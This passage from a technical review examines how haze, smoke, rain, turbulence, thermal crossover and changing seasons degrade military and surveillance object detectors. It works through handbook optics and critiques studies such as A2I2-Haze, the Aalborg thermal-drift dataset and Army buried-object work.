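where K₀ is the contrast close up. The handbook defines visibility V as the range at which an object with a contrast of 1 falls to a contrast of 0.02, roughly the least that a person can see. Setting exp(−bV) = 0.02 gives V = 3.912/b. If visibility is 1 km, b is 3.912 per kilometre, and at 500 metres the surviving contrast is exp(−1.956), or about 14% of the original.

Visibility figures from different sources may not be comparable, because the handbook uses a contrast threshold of 2% and the World Meteorological Organization uses 5%. Air with a visibility of 1 km by the handbook's definition has a visibility of about 770 metres by the WMO's. Neither threshold was set for software, and a detector may fail at a higher or lower contrast than a person would.

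The 14% applies only to a background as bright as the horizon sky. Most military targets stand in front of the ground, and for them the handbook uses the sky-to-ground ratio S, the brightness of the horizon sky divided by that of the ground behind the target. The share of the contrast that survives is

1 / [1 + S(1/T − 1)]

The haze adds about the same amount of light over any terrain, but this light reduces contrast more against dark forest than against bright snow. The table uses the handbook's daytime ratios for the same example, a target at 500 metres in 1 km visibility.

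| Ground behind the target | S, clear sky | Contrast left | S, overcast | Contrast left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh snow | 0.2 | 45% | 1 | 14% |
| Desert | 1.4 | 11% | 7 | 2.3% |
| Forest | 5 | 3.2% | 25 | 0.7% |

In the same haze, a target in front of snow under a clear sky therefore keeps about 70 times as much of its original contrast as one in front of forest under cloud. This does not show that vehicles are easier to find in snow, because the original contrast also depends on the terrain. Reporting only the visibility during a test leaves out much of what determines how hard it is to find targets in the images.

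### Particle size and wavelength

A particle blocks light most effectively when its radius is close to the wavelength. The Department of Defense expresses this as an efficiency, Q, which is the area of the beam that a particle affects divided by the particle's cross-section. Q reaches about 4 when the radius and wavelength are similar and settles near 2 for much larger particles. For much smaller particles, Q falls with the fourth power of the wavelength, so doubling the wavelength cuts scattering to a sixteenth.

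For a spherical particle of radius r and density ρ, dividing the blocked area Qπr² by the mass (4/3)πr³ρ gives

α = 3Q / (4ρr)

A gram of water in droplets of 0.5 micrometres radius blocks visible light over an area of about 6 square metres, assuming an extinction efficiency (Q) of 4. The same gram in raindrops of 1 millimetre radius, with a Q of 2, blocks 0.0015 square metres, one four-thousandth as much.

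The small droplets in haze and oil smoke scatter long-wave infrared, at about 10 micrometres, far less than visible light because they are much smaller than the infrared wavelength. A thermal camera can therefore see through some haze and oil smoke that is opaque to the eye. In haze with a visibility of 5 km, the extinction coefficient is 0.78 per kilometre for visible light and, in the handbook's figures, 0.06 to 0.11 for thermal radiation. Over 2 km, about 21% of the visible light and 80% to 89% of the thermal radiation get through.

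Fog reduces this advantage because its droplets are larger. For fog that forms over ground cooling at night, with a visibility of 1 km, the handbook's thermal coefficients range from 0.9 to 5.1 per kilometre depending on wavelength, compared with 3.9 for visible light. The fog is therefore much clearer at some infrared wavelengths than it is to the eye, and less clear at others. Two fogs with the same visibility can also have different droplet sizes, so visibility is a poor guide to how well a thermal camera will work.

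Raindrops are much larger than both visible and thermal wavelengths, so they block both about equally. The handbook gives an extinction coefficient of 0.36 per kilometre for both in widespread rain of 1 millimetre an hour, which means about 70% of the radiation gets through a kilometre of rain. Drizzle blocks more than a thunderstorm at the same rainfall rate because its water falls in smaller drops.

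Dust contains particles of many sizes, so it too affects visible and infrared sensors almost alike, though somewhat less in the thermal bands. The plume behind a moving column can reveal the vehicles' location while obscuring their type. A detector trained mainly on moving vehicles could learn to rely on the plume and then miss the same vehicles when they are parked.

Water vapour blocks thermal radiation even without droplets. According to the handbook, 5 km of dry air (0 °C, 10% relative humidity) lets through 93% of long-wave and 62% of mid-wave radiation. In humid air (30 °C, 90% relative humidity), the figures fall to 4% and 25%. A long-wave camera therefore has the advantage on a cold, dry day, and a mid-wave camera over long distances in the tropics, even if the air looks equally clear in both cases.

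According to the U.S. Army field manual *Battlefield Weather Effects*, smoke, haze and dust defeat daylight sights more easily than other sights. The thermal sights on Apache helicopters and M1 tanks can work through thin white phosphorus smoke and some other obscurants that stop visible and near-infrared devices, but they show less detail.

An enemy can also choose a smoke based on the sensor it wants to block. The Army's M56E1 smoke generator uses fog oil against visible sensors, graphite against infrared and carbon fibre against radar. Phosphorus smoke can hide a vehicle in a thermal image and, because it is hot, can also create bright patches that resemble one. It may therefore cause both missed targets and false alarms.

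### Turbulence

Even air without particles can degrade an image. Sunlight heats the ground, and warm and cool pockets of air mix above it. These pockets bend light by slightly different amounts because air's refractive index depends on its temperature. According to the U.S. Army, the effect can make a building seem to move or a target disappear, and observers have seen it over snow at −25 °F (−32 °C) as well as in high heat.

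Engineers measure its strength with the refractive-index structure parameter, Cₙ². They first take the average squared temperature difference between two points a distance d apart and divide it by d^(2/3), which gives the temperature structure parameter C_T². For dry air at pressure P in millibars and temperature T in kelvins, the handbook's relation is then

Cₙ² = (79 × 10⁻⁶ · P/T²)² · C_T²

At sea level and 20 °C, the refractive index of air changes by slightly less than one millionth per degree. Typical temperature differences of 0.16 °C between points 10 centimetres apart give a Cₙ², the standard measure of optical turbulence strength, of about 10⁻¹³ m^(−2/3). The Department of Defense notes that turbulence is strongest in the middle of the day and weakest shortly before dawn and after sunset.

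The Fried parameter, r₀, converts this into an effect on the image. It is roughly the widest lens that turbulence leaves useful. A wider lens collects more light but does not give a sharper long-exposure image. For light from a distant source crossing a path of length L (now in metres) with uniform turbulence,

r₀ = [0.423 · (2π/λ)² · Cₙ² · L]^(−3/5)

where λ is the wavelength. With Cₙ² at 10⁻¹³ and a path of 2 km, r₀ is about 4 millimetres for green light and 12 centimetres for infrared at 10 micrometres. A daylight camera with a 10-centimetre lens could separate details about 1 centimetre apart at that range in still air. Turbulence limits it to about 30 centimetres. A thermal camera with the same lens could separate only about 20 centimetres to begin with, and turbulence makes little difference to it.

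In a short exposure, turbulence both warps and blurs the image. Light from different parts of a vehicle crosses different pockets of air, so one part of the outline shifts left while another shifts up, and the pattern changes from frame to frame. *Augmentation of Atmospheric Turbulence Effects on Thermal Adapted Object Detection Models* (Uzun, Dursun and Akagündüz, 2022) simulated both effects in software. Thermal street images from a car-mounted camera were blurred, then each pixel was moved sideways and vertically by random amounts, which were smoothed so that neighbouring pixels moved together. At the four turbulence strengths used, the average shift works out at 1.8, 3.5, 7.1 and 10.6 pixels.

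Three detectors were tested on cars and people at each level of turbulence. The weakest level lowered their mean average precision (mAP) by 0.8 to 1.4 points, the second by 2.7 to 4.9, and the strongest by 20 to 29. Small objects were affected most. The score of one detector, VfNet, fell from 41.1 to 12.1 for objects under 32 by 32 pixels and from 76.8 to 61.1 for those over 96 by 96. Scoring may account for part of this difference, because warping moves an object's edges, and the same shift reduces the overlap between the predicted and labelled boxes more when the object is small.

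Uzun and colleagues also trained each detector on a mix of clear and turbulent images. If we use the score of the detector trained on this mix in place of the score of a model trained in the deployment condition, we can divide the drop into signal loss and mismatch gap as follows.

| Detector | Clear images | Strongest turbulence | Strongest turbulence, mixed training | Signal loss | Mismatch gap |
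|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VfNet | 52.4 | 23.0 | 38.9 | 13.5 | 15.9 |
| TOOD | 46.1 | 26.0 | 35.4 | 10.7 | 9.4 |
| YOLOR | 53.1 | 31.1 | 39.7 | 13.4 | 8.6 |

Between about 40% and 55% of the drop was therefore mismatch. As with the mixed models in *WILDS*, the true share may be higher.

The turbulence levels are harder to accept as realistic. Uzun and colleagues considered them so, and calculated that they displace objects by an average of 0.23 to 1.37 metres at a distance of 100 metres. Each pixel of their wide-angle camera covers about 1.2 thousandths of a radian. In the worked example above, turbulence over 2 km spreads green light across only about an eighth of that angle, and thermal radiation across less, so real turbulence would hardly show in their camera's images at 100 metres. The scores are more useful as a guide to a long telephoto lens, whose pixels each cover a much smaller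 angle, although it would also show different scenes.

### Detectors in real smoke

An Army-funded project combined measured smoke, as in the trials of the 1970s, with modern detectors, which most studies test without it. To make the dataset A2I2-Haze, described in *A Multi-purpose Realistic Haze Benchmark with Quantifiable Haze Levels and Ground Truth* (Narayanan, Hu and colleagues, 2022), the project filled a test range in Maryland with fog-oil smoke from M56E1 generators. A drone filmed the scene from 15 to 50 metres up, and a small ground robot filmed from inside the smoke. The objects included civilian cars, vans and pickup trucks, mannequins, barrels and barriers, on grass or among concrete slabs.

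Laser transmissometers measured how much red light passed through the smoke, from 100% down to less than 1%. Black and white boards in the scene gave a second measure, since their contrast falls as the smoke thickens. The researchers then matched smoky frames with clear frames of the same scene. People could not reliably see where to draw the boxes in the robot's images, so the team worked out each object's position from a laser-scanned map, projected it into the image and corrected the result by hand.

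The researchers tested four detectors on vehicles, using 119 smoky drone images and 200 smoky ground images. On the untreated images, average precision (averaged over strict overlap thresholds) ranged from 38.1 to 51.4 for the drone set and from 20.9 to 47.9 for the ground set. These scores are low, but they do not show how much the smoke reduced accuracy, because Narayanan and colleagues give no score for the same scenes without smoke. They also report one average for each test set and do not break it down by smoke density, although the transmissometer readings were meant to make such comparisons possible.

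The two transmissometers measured the smoke along only two lines. The cloud was uneven, so the smoke between the drone and a particular car may have been much thicker or thinner than they recorded. There were also few vehicles and only two backgrounds, and the labelled ground images show a single arrangement of objects. The small contrast boards used in measuring the smoke caused false alarms, because the detector YOLOX often mistook them for vehicles.

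### Removing haze before detection

Dehazing software tries to recover the clear scene from a hazy image. Most methods start from the same model of how haze forms an image:

I(x) = t(x)·J(x) + (1 − t(x))·A

I(x) is the brightness that the camera records at pixel x, J(x) is the brightness it would record in clear air, and A is the brightness of the light that the haze scatters. The transmission t(x) is exp(−bd) in uniform haze, where d is the distance to the object at that pixel. Where t is 1, the image is clear, and where it is close to 0, the image shows only haze. Once the software has estimated t and A, it can reverse the equation:

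J(x) = [I(x) − (1 − t(x))·A] / t(x)

This restores contrast, but it also multiplies the camera's noise. Suppose a vehicle differs from the road by 70 grey levels in clear air, and the camera's noise is about 2 levels. At a transmission of 14%, the difference shrinks to 10 levels. Dividing by 0.14 brings it back to 70, but also raises the noise to 14. The difference is five times the noise both before and after the division, compared with 35 times in clear air.

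Restoring contrast may make an image much easier for a person to read. It also helps a detector trained on clear images, because the restored image is more like them. A detector that has already learned to work at low contrast gains less. Restoration does not recover the lost signal, except to the extent that a dehazing network correctly guesses missing detail using what it learned from clear images.

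Narayanan and colleagues applied seven dehazing methods to the training and test images and measured the effect on detectors. The table gives the average precision for vehicles without dehazing, then the range across the seven methods.

| Detector | Drone, no dehazing | Drone, dehazed | Ground, no dehazing | Ground, dehazed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 42.8 | 42.9 to 53.9 | 34.2 | 34.2 to 40.2 |
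| Faster R-CNN | 38.1 | 37.4 to 50.1 | 44.3 | 44.3 to 50.5 |
| CenterNet | 51.4 | 51.5 to 57.7 | 47.9 | 45.9 to 49.3 |
| YOLOX | 39.5 | 37.0 to 41.8 | 20.9 | 20.8 to 32.2 |

Dehazing raised the score in 45 of the 56 combinations of detector, method and viewpoint, lowered it in nine and left it unchanged in two. It can therefore help detectors as well as human viewers, but the benefit depends on the method and the detector. Five of the seven methods lowered YOLOX's score on drone images, although dehazing raised it by up to 11 points on the robot's images. Many of the changes are under one point and, with so few test images and no error margins, may be due to chance.

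Cycle-DehazeNet, the researchers' own method, produced most of the largest gains. Smoke in their images lay mainly near the corners, so they gave those areas more weight in training. That probably helped on this dataset, but the gain may be smaller at another site, where smoke may not gather in the corners. Most of the other methods that did well were designed for uneven haze.

The researchers also used the drone's recorded altitude to train detectors that varied less with height, which improved all four detectors by about two to three points without dehazing. YOLOX reached 41.8, matching its best score with dehazing. The study did not test human viewers, so it cannot show whether the images that looked best to people were also best for detectors.

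### Simulated weather

Real smoke is expensive and hard to control, so researchers often use software to add weather to clear images. Synthetic fog usually follows the haze equation above, with a chosen visibility and an estimate of the distance to each pixel. The scene, the objects and the labels stay exactly the same, so any change in the score comes from the added fog. But the software often assumes that haze is uniform, and real smoke is not. A dehazing method that reverses the same equation may therefore do better on synthetic fog than on real fog.

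*O-HAZE* (2018) contains photographs of 45 outdoor scenes, taken with and without vapour from two professional haze machines at the same camera settings. The droplets were mostly 1 to 10 micrometres across, similar to those in natural haze, and a fan spread them evenly. The scenes were only about 30 metres deep, so the researchers used a dense liquid to imitate the effect of natural haze over longer distances. The vapour produces real scattering, but a 30-metre scene cannot reproduce how few pixels distant objects cover in natural haze.

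Rain and snow are harder to simulate. Drawing streaks over a photograph doesn't reproduce the drops that real rain leaves on the lens or the reflections it creates on the ground. Pettersen and Zhu added fog, rain, snow and four lighting effects to road images, but acknowledge that it remains uncertain whether software reproduces what happens to a real sensor.

A test published in February 2026 increases each of seven effects in steps until the detector fails, then records the intensity at that point as a percentage of the maximum. The detector's score is the average over the images. Faster R-CNN scored 71.9% across the seven effects, while the two YOLO detectors scored about 43%. Unlike a test at one fixed intensity, this method shows how a detector fails as conditions worsen. But the percentages have no fixed relation to metres of visibility or millimetres of rain, so a commander cannot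 use them to decide when to stop relying on a detector.

The measure also compares a detector's result on the altered image with its own result on the original, so a detector that finds few objects in clear weather can score well if those few detections are stable. This may partly explain why the ranking differs in real smoke, where Faster R-CNN had the lowest score of the four detectors on untreated drone images, though it beat both YOLO models on images taken from the ground. Both studies tested YOLOv5, but their other YOLO models and test images differed, so the comparison does not show that the simulation is wrong. Still, a good result in synthetic weather is weak evidence for choosing a detector to use in smoke.

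## Day, night and climate in thermal and low-light imagery

Thermal cameras need no light, so they can work day and night. *Infrared Variation Optimized Deep Convolutional Neural Network* (Kim, Song and Kim, 2017) gives this as the reason for the long military interest in infrared automatic target recognition (ATR), but describes the problem as still unsolved. A tank with a hot engine stands out in complete darkness, but its thermal image also depends on how long the sun has shone on it, when the engine last ran, whether it has rained and what ground it stands on.

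### Visible cameras and image intensifiers at night

Photons reach a camera at random, so if a pixel collects N photons on average, the count varies by about √N between exposures. Suppose a daylight pixel collects 10,000 photons, with random variation, or noise, of 100. A vehicle 10% brighter than the road then differs from it by 1,000 photons, ten times the noise. At 25 photons per pixel, the difference is 2.5 photons, half the noise of 5. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves, and blurs the whole scene if the camera is on a drone.

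Full moonlight is about 400,000 times weaker than sunlight, and starlight is a few hundred times weaker than moonlight. An image intensifier multiplies the few photons that arrive but also multiplies their random variation. Most intensifiers show no colour. Headlights or flares can spread into halos that hide nearby objects. Under thick cloud or trees, there may be too little light to amplify.

The driving-video results of Yu and colleagues suggested that much of this drop comes from signal loss, so methods that adapt daytime models to night images can address only part of it.

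### Heat contrast over 24 hours

A thermal camera can show a vehicle's outline only if the vehicle and its background give off different amounts of heat radiation. *Performance modeling of electro-optical devices for military target acquisition* (2019) calculates the chance of recognising a target from this difference. The calculation starts with the temperature difference at the target, ΔT_i, and reduces it for the air along the range R:

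ΔT_a = ΔT_i · exp(−bR)

where b is the extinction coefficient. A measured curve for the camera gives the finest pattern of light and dark lines that it can show at the remaining difference, ΔT_a. Multiplying this by the target's angular size gives N, the number of line pairs that fit across the target. The probability of recognition is then

P = (N/N₅₀)^E / [1 + (N/N₅₀)^E], with E = 2.7 + 0.7(N/N₅₀)

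where N₅₀ is the number of line pairs that gives a 50% chance.

As an example, a hypothetical camera that resolves ln(ΔT_a/0.02 °C) line pairs per milliradian views a vehicle 2.3 metres high from 2 km away, with b at 0.2 per kilometre and N₅₀ at 4. If the vehicle is 4 °C warmer than the ground, the probability is 78%. With everything else unchanged, it falls to 51% at 1 °C and 18% at 0.25 °C.

The temperature difference between a vehicle and the ground passes through zero during an ordinary day, because most surfaces warm in sunlight and cool at night by different amounts. In the invented example below, both have a mean surface temperature of 15 °C and are warmest at 14:00, but the parked vehicle varies by 12 °C either side of the mean and the ground by 8 °C. The last column adds 3 °C to the vehicle's temperature for a recently used engine.

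| Time | Vehicle, engine cold | Ground | Difference | Difference, engine warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | 3 °C | 7 °C | −4 °C | −1 °C |
| 08:00 | 15 °C | 15 °C | 0 °C | +3 °C |
| 14:00 | 27 °C | 23 °C | +4 °C | +7 °C |
| 20:00 | 15 °C | 15 °C | 0 °C | +3 °C |

The cold vehicle has thermal crossovers at 08:00 and 20:00. Around each, the temperature difference stays below half a degree for just under an hour. If cloud halves both daily swings, this period lengthens to almost two hours. The warm engine moves the crossovers to about 23:15 and 04:45, and an extra 5 °C would remove them.

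The parts of a vehicle differ in temperature. Driving warms the engine deck, exhaust, tracks and wheels, and the sides facing the sun heat up before those in shade. Different parts therefore match the ground's temperature at different times, and the outline breaks up before it disappears. Bare metal also reflects the cold sky, so it can look colder than it is.

Thermal contrast depends as much on the background as on the vehicle. Dry sand heats and cools quickly, wet soil and water do so slowly, and leaves stay close to the air temperature. A vehicle that moves from a road to a meadow may therefore reach thermal crossover, when its temperature matches the background's, at a different hour. Rain cools both the vehicle and the ground and brings their temperatures closer together.

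*MineInsight* (2025), a dataset for mine-clearing robots, shows that air temperature is a poor guide to how the ground looks in thermal imagery. The team recorded three forest tracks in one afternoon, while the air stayed between 12.5 and 13.6 °C. The first track, recorded under an overcast sky soon after 13:00, had a uniform thermal background. On the second, about two hours later, leaf-covered ground contrasted with exposed soil. The third, recorded at twilight, had a mixed pattern as the soil and foliage cooled. The tracks also differed in vegetation, so the time of day does not explain all of the change.

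Crossovers cause signal loss. At 02:00 in the example, the problem is instead a mismatch gap. The vehicle contrasts with the ground as strongly as at 14:00, but now the vehicle is colder, so it appears dark on a light background. A detector trained on afternoon images may miss it.

The camera's processing can add to both problems. Most thermal cameras convert a wide range of sensor readings to 256 grey levels and continually adjust the conversion to suit the scene. If the scene spans 20 °C, a vehicle 2 °C warmer than the ground differs from it by about 25 levels. If a fire stretches the span to 100 °C, the difference shrinks to about 5 levels, even though the vehicle and the ground are the same temperature as before.

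### Simulated seasons and hours

Real infrared images of military vehicles are scarce, so Kim and colleagues generated theirs with OKTAL-SE, a program that calculates how a scene would appear to a thermal camera. They showed how the same target's appearance changes between March and November, with the time of day (09:00, 15:00 and 21:00), and in clear, cloudy and rainy weather. The set has 16 vehicles, ten of them military, including a T-72 tank and a BMP-3 infantry fighting vehicle. The camera looks steeply down, as from a drone, and each pixel covers 5 centimetres. The main training set contains 4,608 images, showing each vehicle from 72 directions at four camera angles.

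Kim and colleagues first trained a network on these images together with noisy and long-wave versions. Its error on the training images stuck at about 15%. They then processed every image before it reached the network. One step rescales the brightness I so that the darkest pixel becomes 0 and the brightest 255:

I′ = 255 · (I − I_min) / (I_max − I_min)

A second step blurs the image slightly to suppress noise. On one line of pixels through the T-72, these steps cut the average variation between normal, noisy, cloudy and blurred versions from 51.7 grey levels to 12.1. The network could then learn the full training set.

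The tests do not cover the seasons, hours and weather that the simulator can produce. Kim and colleagues made their test images by adding blur and noise to the training images. Their network performed better under both blur and noise than three networks given edges or similar features instead of the processed image. A network that had only memorised the 4,608 views could also do well in such a test.

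Rescaling can correct a thermal image that is too pale or too dark, but not one in which light and dark are reversed. Near a thermal crossover, rescaling amplifies the little contrast that remains, but like dehazing, it also amplifies the noise. The smoothing step then removes some of the noise but also some fine detail.

### One harbour camera through the seasons

In 2021, Nikolov, Philipsen and colleagues published the Long-term Thermal Drift dataset in *Seasons in Drift*. It contains 298 hours of long-wave video from a civilian surveillance camera on the harbour front in Aalborg, Denmark. They recorded a two-minute clip every half hour from May to September 2020 and from January to May 2021, and matched each clip with local weather records. Because the camera and place stay the same, the comparison avoids much of the variation that comes with moving to a new site. Between seasons, people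 in the video change from appearing lighter than the background to appearing darker.

Nikolov and colleagues trained two detectors to find people, using 100 February images drawn from the coldest day, the week that began with it, or the whole month. They tested the detectors on 100 images from each of January, April and August. The table gives average precision at the common IoU threshold of 0.5.

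| Detector | February training images | January | April | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | Coldest day | 80.1 | 53.9 | 52.4 |
| YOLOv5 | Week | 79.4 | 45.4 | 48.6 |
| YOLOv5 | Month | 79.3 | 48.6 | 48.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | Coldest day | 67.6 | 32.3 | 33.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | Week | 67.4 | 27.9 | 30.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | Month | 64.0 | 25.6 | 31.8 |

Scores fell by 26 to 40 points between January and the later months. In the table, detectors trained on a single day scored highest in every test month, although Nikolov and colleagues concluded that images from a longer period gave better and more stable models. Each set had only 100 images, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

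The drop does not simply follow temperature either. April was about as hard as August, although its average temperature of 4.5 °C was closer to February's −0.5 °C than to August's 16.9 °C. April was also the most humid month in the recordings, averaging 97%.

The researchers correlated each model's performance with the weather to look for causes. Temperature and humidity had the strongest correlations overall. The coefficients were 0.26 for both variables with YOLOv5, and 0.35 for temperature and 0.46 for humidity with Faster R-CNN. Squared, these values mean that either variable alone accounts for 7% to 21% of the variation in a detector's score. The correlations were often stronger for autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce normal images and give large errors when a scene looks unfamiliar. The simplest autoencoder had a correlation of 0.68 with temperature. Unfamiliar heat patterns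 therefore disrupted the reconstruction of the whole scene more than the detection of people in it.

Whether it was day or night had little direct connection with detection. The correlation was 0.05 for YOLOv5, too small to distinguish from chance, and 0.15 for Faster R-CNN. Darkness itself hardly mattered at this harbour, which supports part of the original case for infrared. Comparing all day images with all night images could still hide trouble at particular hours, because it averages over the thermal crossovers.

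Nikolov and colleagues also tried to detect when a model needed new training data. Their program compared the autoencoder's errors, temperature, humidity and time of day with those from February, and signalled a lasting change on 5 March. Adding 100 images from the following week raised YOLOv5's score from 48.6 to 66.4 in April and from 48.3 to 61.1 in August. It also raised the January score from 79.3 to 86.9, although January was as cold as February, so some of the gain probably came from doubling the number of images. A control with 100 extra February images would have shown how much.

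The 2022 challenge built on these recordings had far more labels. *ChaLearn LAP Seasons in Drift Challenge* (Johansen, Jacques Junior and colleagues, 2023) describes 1,689 clips with boxes around people, bicycles, motorcycles and vehicles. Entrants could again train on the coldest day, the week it fell in or all of February, and the organisers tested their models month by month. The paper dates the coldest day to 13 February 2020, but the recordings began in May 2020, so the year must be 2021. The table gives mAP for the organisers' standard YOLOv5 and for the winning entry. These scores average over stricter overlap thresholds, so they are not comparable with those above.

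| Model | Training period | January | April | June | July | August | September |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Day | 15.5 | 11.5 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 8.4 | 4.4 |
| Standard | Week | 29.6 | 20.1 | 9.8 | 10.4 | 14.5 | 11.2 |
| Standard | Month | 30.7 | 20.4 | 15.4 | 14.4 | 19.4 | 18.3 |
| Winner | Day | 30.5 | 30.7 | 27.5 | 23.1 | 28.3 | 29.6 |
| Winner | Week | 37.1 | 33.2 | 29.2 | 25.1 | 31.6 | 45.4 |
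| Winner | Month | 41.4 | 34.1 | 29.3 | 25.7 | 31.1 | 47.8 |

With a month of training data, the standard model lost 53% of its January score by July and the winning team's model lost 38%. The team averaged the weights of several trained networks and used neighbouring video frames to confirm weak detections. This improved the model in every month but did not remove the summer drop.

More winter images mainly helped in winter. Going from a day to a month of training data raised the winner's score by 11 points in January and by less than three in July and August. The second-place team trained on only one week of images even when it could use the whole month, because it found that the rest did not help. September does not fit this pattern. The winner scored higher in September than in January when it trained on a week or a month of images, while the standard model did badly in September. Johansen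 and colleagues do not explain why, and the September images may differ in something other than the weather.

They also found that scores fell at higher temperatures and rose at higher humidity. They suggest that scores rose with humidity because humid days tend to have continuous cloud, which gives a more even thermal image than broken cloud. An even background can therefore help a detector, as long as people remain warmer or colder than their surroundings. Temperature is not the only possible cause of the drop, because summer scenes may also differ in the number of people and their clothing.

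Neither study reports a model trained in summer, which is needed to tell how much of the July drop is signal loss. *LTDv2* (Parola, Aakerberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a second version of the dataset, which covers nine months and has more than a million frames, almost seven million labelled objects and weather records for each clip. The challenge data already contained 6.9 million labelled objects in four classes, so the two collections probably overlap heavily. Researchers can use these labels to train separate models for January and July, although the results would still come from one harbour.

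### Adding soil and weather readings to the image

A classifier might do better with soil moisture as an input, since the same object may look different in wet and dry soil. The US Army's Cold Regions Research and Engineering Laboratory in New Hampshire has tried this, mostly with buried objects. In *Environmentally Informed Buried Object Recognition*, Bragdon, Truong and Clausen (2022) used a bare plot of sandy soil, about 3 metres square, with two plastic and two aluminium boxes buried in it. Each box measured 40 by 40 by 20 centimetres, and its top was 5 or 25 centimetres below the surface. A long-wave camera photographed the plot every five minutes from May to November 2018.

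Buried objects follow a different daily cycle from vehicles. A thermal camera records only the soil surface, which warms and cools differently above a buried object. According to Bragdon and colleagues, these objects often become easier to see near dawn, fade by midday when they and the soil reach similar temperatures, and reappear after sunset. Rain can hide them because water seeping through the soil evens out the temperature.

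The laboratory's method has two steps. The first smooths the image, looks for edges and marks patches that stand out. A patch passes if

mean(image) − mean(patch) > α · σ(image)

where σ is the standard deviation of brightness across the image and α sets the sensitivity. With α at 0.5, as in the study, and a standard deviation of 16 grey levels, a patch must differ from the average by more than 8 levels. As printed, the rule accepts only patches darker than the average, which in a normal thermal image means colder ones. The laboratory would need an absolute difference to catch warm patches as well, so the printed formula may be incomplete.

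The second step decides whether each patch contains a buried object. One neural network turns the patch into 100 numbers. Another turns five readings (soil moisture, sunlight, air temperature, air pressure and humidity) into eight numbers. The final layers combine all 108 into a yes or no. This step can remove false alarms, but it cannot find an object that the first step missed.

Bragdon and colleagues trained the classifier on patches from 131 days and tested it on patches from 55 other days. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen patch with an object higher than a randomly chosen patch without one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Adding the five readings to the image raised the AUC from 0.51 to 0.92 and accuracy from 45% to 83%. Errors were more common in wet soil and near freezing.

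This gain may come mainly from using air temperature as a clue to the date, rather than from recognising objects better in different weather. The researchers buried the boxes on 11 July and, to balance the data, included images from before then, in which all patches should count as empty. A classifier given the air temperature could learn that cold autumn days come after the burial, so a patch from one is more likely to contain a box. The team assigned days to training and testing at random, so both sets include days from before and after the burial, and the same shortcut would work in both.

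The image-only result adds to this doubt, since that classifier reached an AUC of 0.90 on its training images but did no better than guessing on new days. The study does not include a third classifier given only the five readings, which would show how much they predict without any image. A test restricted to images taken after the burial would also help.

A related technical report by Clausen, Truong and colleagues, *Buried-object-detection improvements incorporating environmental phenomenology into signature physics*, claims a 50% improvement over standard recognition software. The abstract does not define the measure, so the figure could refer to false alarms, detections or something else.

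The laboratory has since collected images of buried and surface objects in New Hampshire, Mississippi, Arizona and Panama. A later version of the method compresses the environmental readings with an autoencoder, which lets it handle missing measurements. The researchers test it on a climate absent from the training data, such as tropical Panama after training in a subtropical or a dissimilar climate, and also test whether simulated images help. The public summary describes these tests but gives no scores. A new climate is a much harder test than new days at one plot, because soil, vegetation and rainfall all change and seasonal patterns learned in New Hampshire would be useless.

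Rybarski, Korotkin and colleagues (2025) also studied buried and surface targets for the laboratory in *Environmental Conditions Controlling Spatial and Temporal Thermal Contrast*. Most of the work still concerns buried objects, which have no engine, tracks or visible outline, so the reported gain is weak evidence about finding tanks.

### Separating the scene from the camera

Thermal crossover also makes drones harder to detect. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (Lenhard, Kels and Koch, 2026) compared seven YOLO detectors on CST, a large collection of long-wave video that labels the drones affected by crossover. One of the larger models, YOLOv8l, found 62% of the drones without crossover and 35% of those with it. Crossover affected more than half of the labelled drones in the collection.

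Lenhard and colleagues caution that they cannot fully separate the effect of crossover from other causes of missed detections, because drones that match the temperature of their surroundings may also appear more often in front of buildings or be farther away. In the same tests, the detector found 88% of drones over water and 78% against the sky, but only 36% in front of buildings and 32% in urban scenes. Very small drones were also much harder to find.

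The detection rates also depend on the confidence threshold. At the chosen threshold, only 3% of YOLOv8l's boxes were wrong, but it missed 54% of all drones. The smaller YOLOv8s missed 42%, but 37% of its boxes were wrong.

To examine the effect of the camera, Lenhard and colleagues used recordings of the same drone flights from two thermal cameras, one made by FLIR and the other by InfraTec. They trained one detector on each camera's harbour images and tested both detectors on both cameras' images from a university campus. This design separates the drop in accuracy due to changing cameras from the drop due to changing locations. The table gives average precision at a lenient overlap threshold of 0.25.

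| Training → test camera | A(S,S) | A(S,T) | A(T,T) | Drop | Signal loss | Mismatch gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLIR → InfraTec | 62.5 | 45.9 | 69.0 | 16.6 | −6.5 | 23.1 |
| InfraTec → FLIR | 69.0 | 61.4 | 62.5 | 7.6 | 6.5 | 1.1 |

The detector trained on InfraTec images did almost as well on FLIR images as the detector trained on FLIR images. However, the FLIR-trained detector scored 23 points lower on InfraTec images than the InfraTec-trained one. Thermal crossover was associated with a 22-point drop in the CST tests, so a change of camera can lower scores as much as the loss of heat contrast, even with the same drones on the same day. Electronics and image processing may not explain the whole gap, because the cameras also had different viewpoints and fields of view, and the InfraTec test set was much smaller.

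Scores differed more between whole datasets. Detectors trained on greyscale images scored below 10 on LRDDv3, where the camera had shown heat in artificial colours. On CST, YOLOv8l's score ranged from 13 to 75 depending on its training data, whereas changing the model only varied the score from 65 to 76. The low scores partly reflect differences in scenery, camera angle and how people drew the bounding boxes, and the study could not isolate the effect of the colours.

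Camera and scene effects can also combine. In one FLIR recording, the contrast of the whole picture suddenly changed and the detector lost a drone that remained visible in the following frames. Lenhard and colleagues attribute the change to automatic gain control, the continual adjustment of grey levels described above.

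## Background clutter and false alarms from the 1990s to today

Most of the ground that a detector searches contains no targets, so the false-alarm density depends more on the background than on the targets. A square kilometre at 0.3 metres per pixel contains about 11 million pixels. A detector that tests one box position every eight pixels in each direction makes about 174,000 decisions there, so ten false alarms mean one mistake in about 17,000 decisions. The exact number of decisions is arbitrary, as Dudgeon's objection to false-alarm fractions implies, but it always far exceeds the number of vehicles. Adding ten vehicles to the area would barely change the number of false alarms, but replacing its fields with houses could multiply it.

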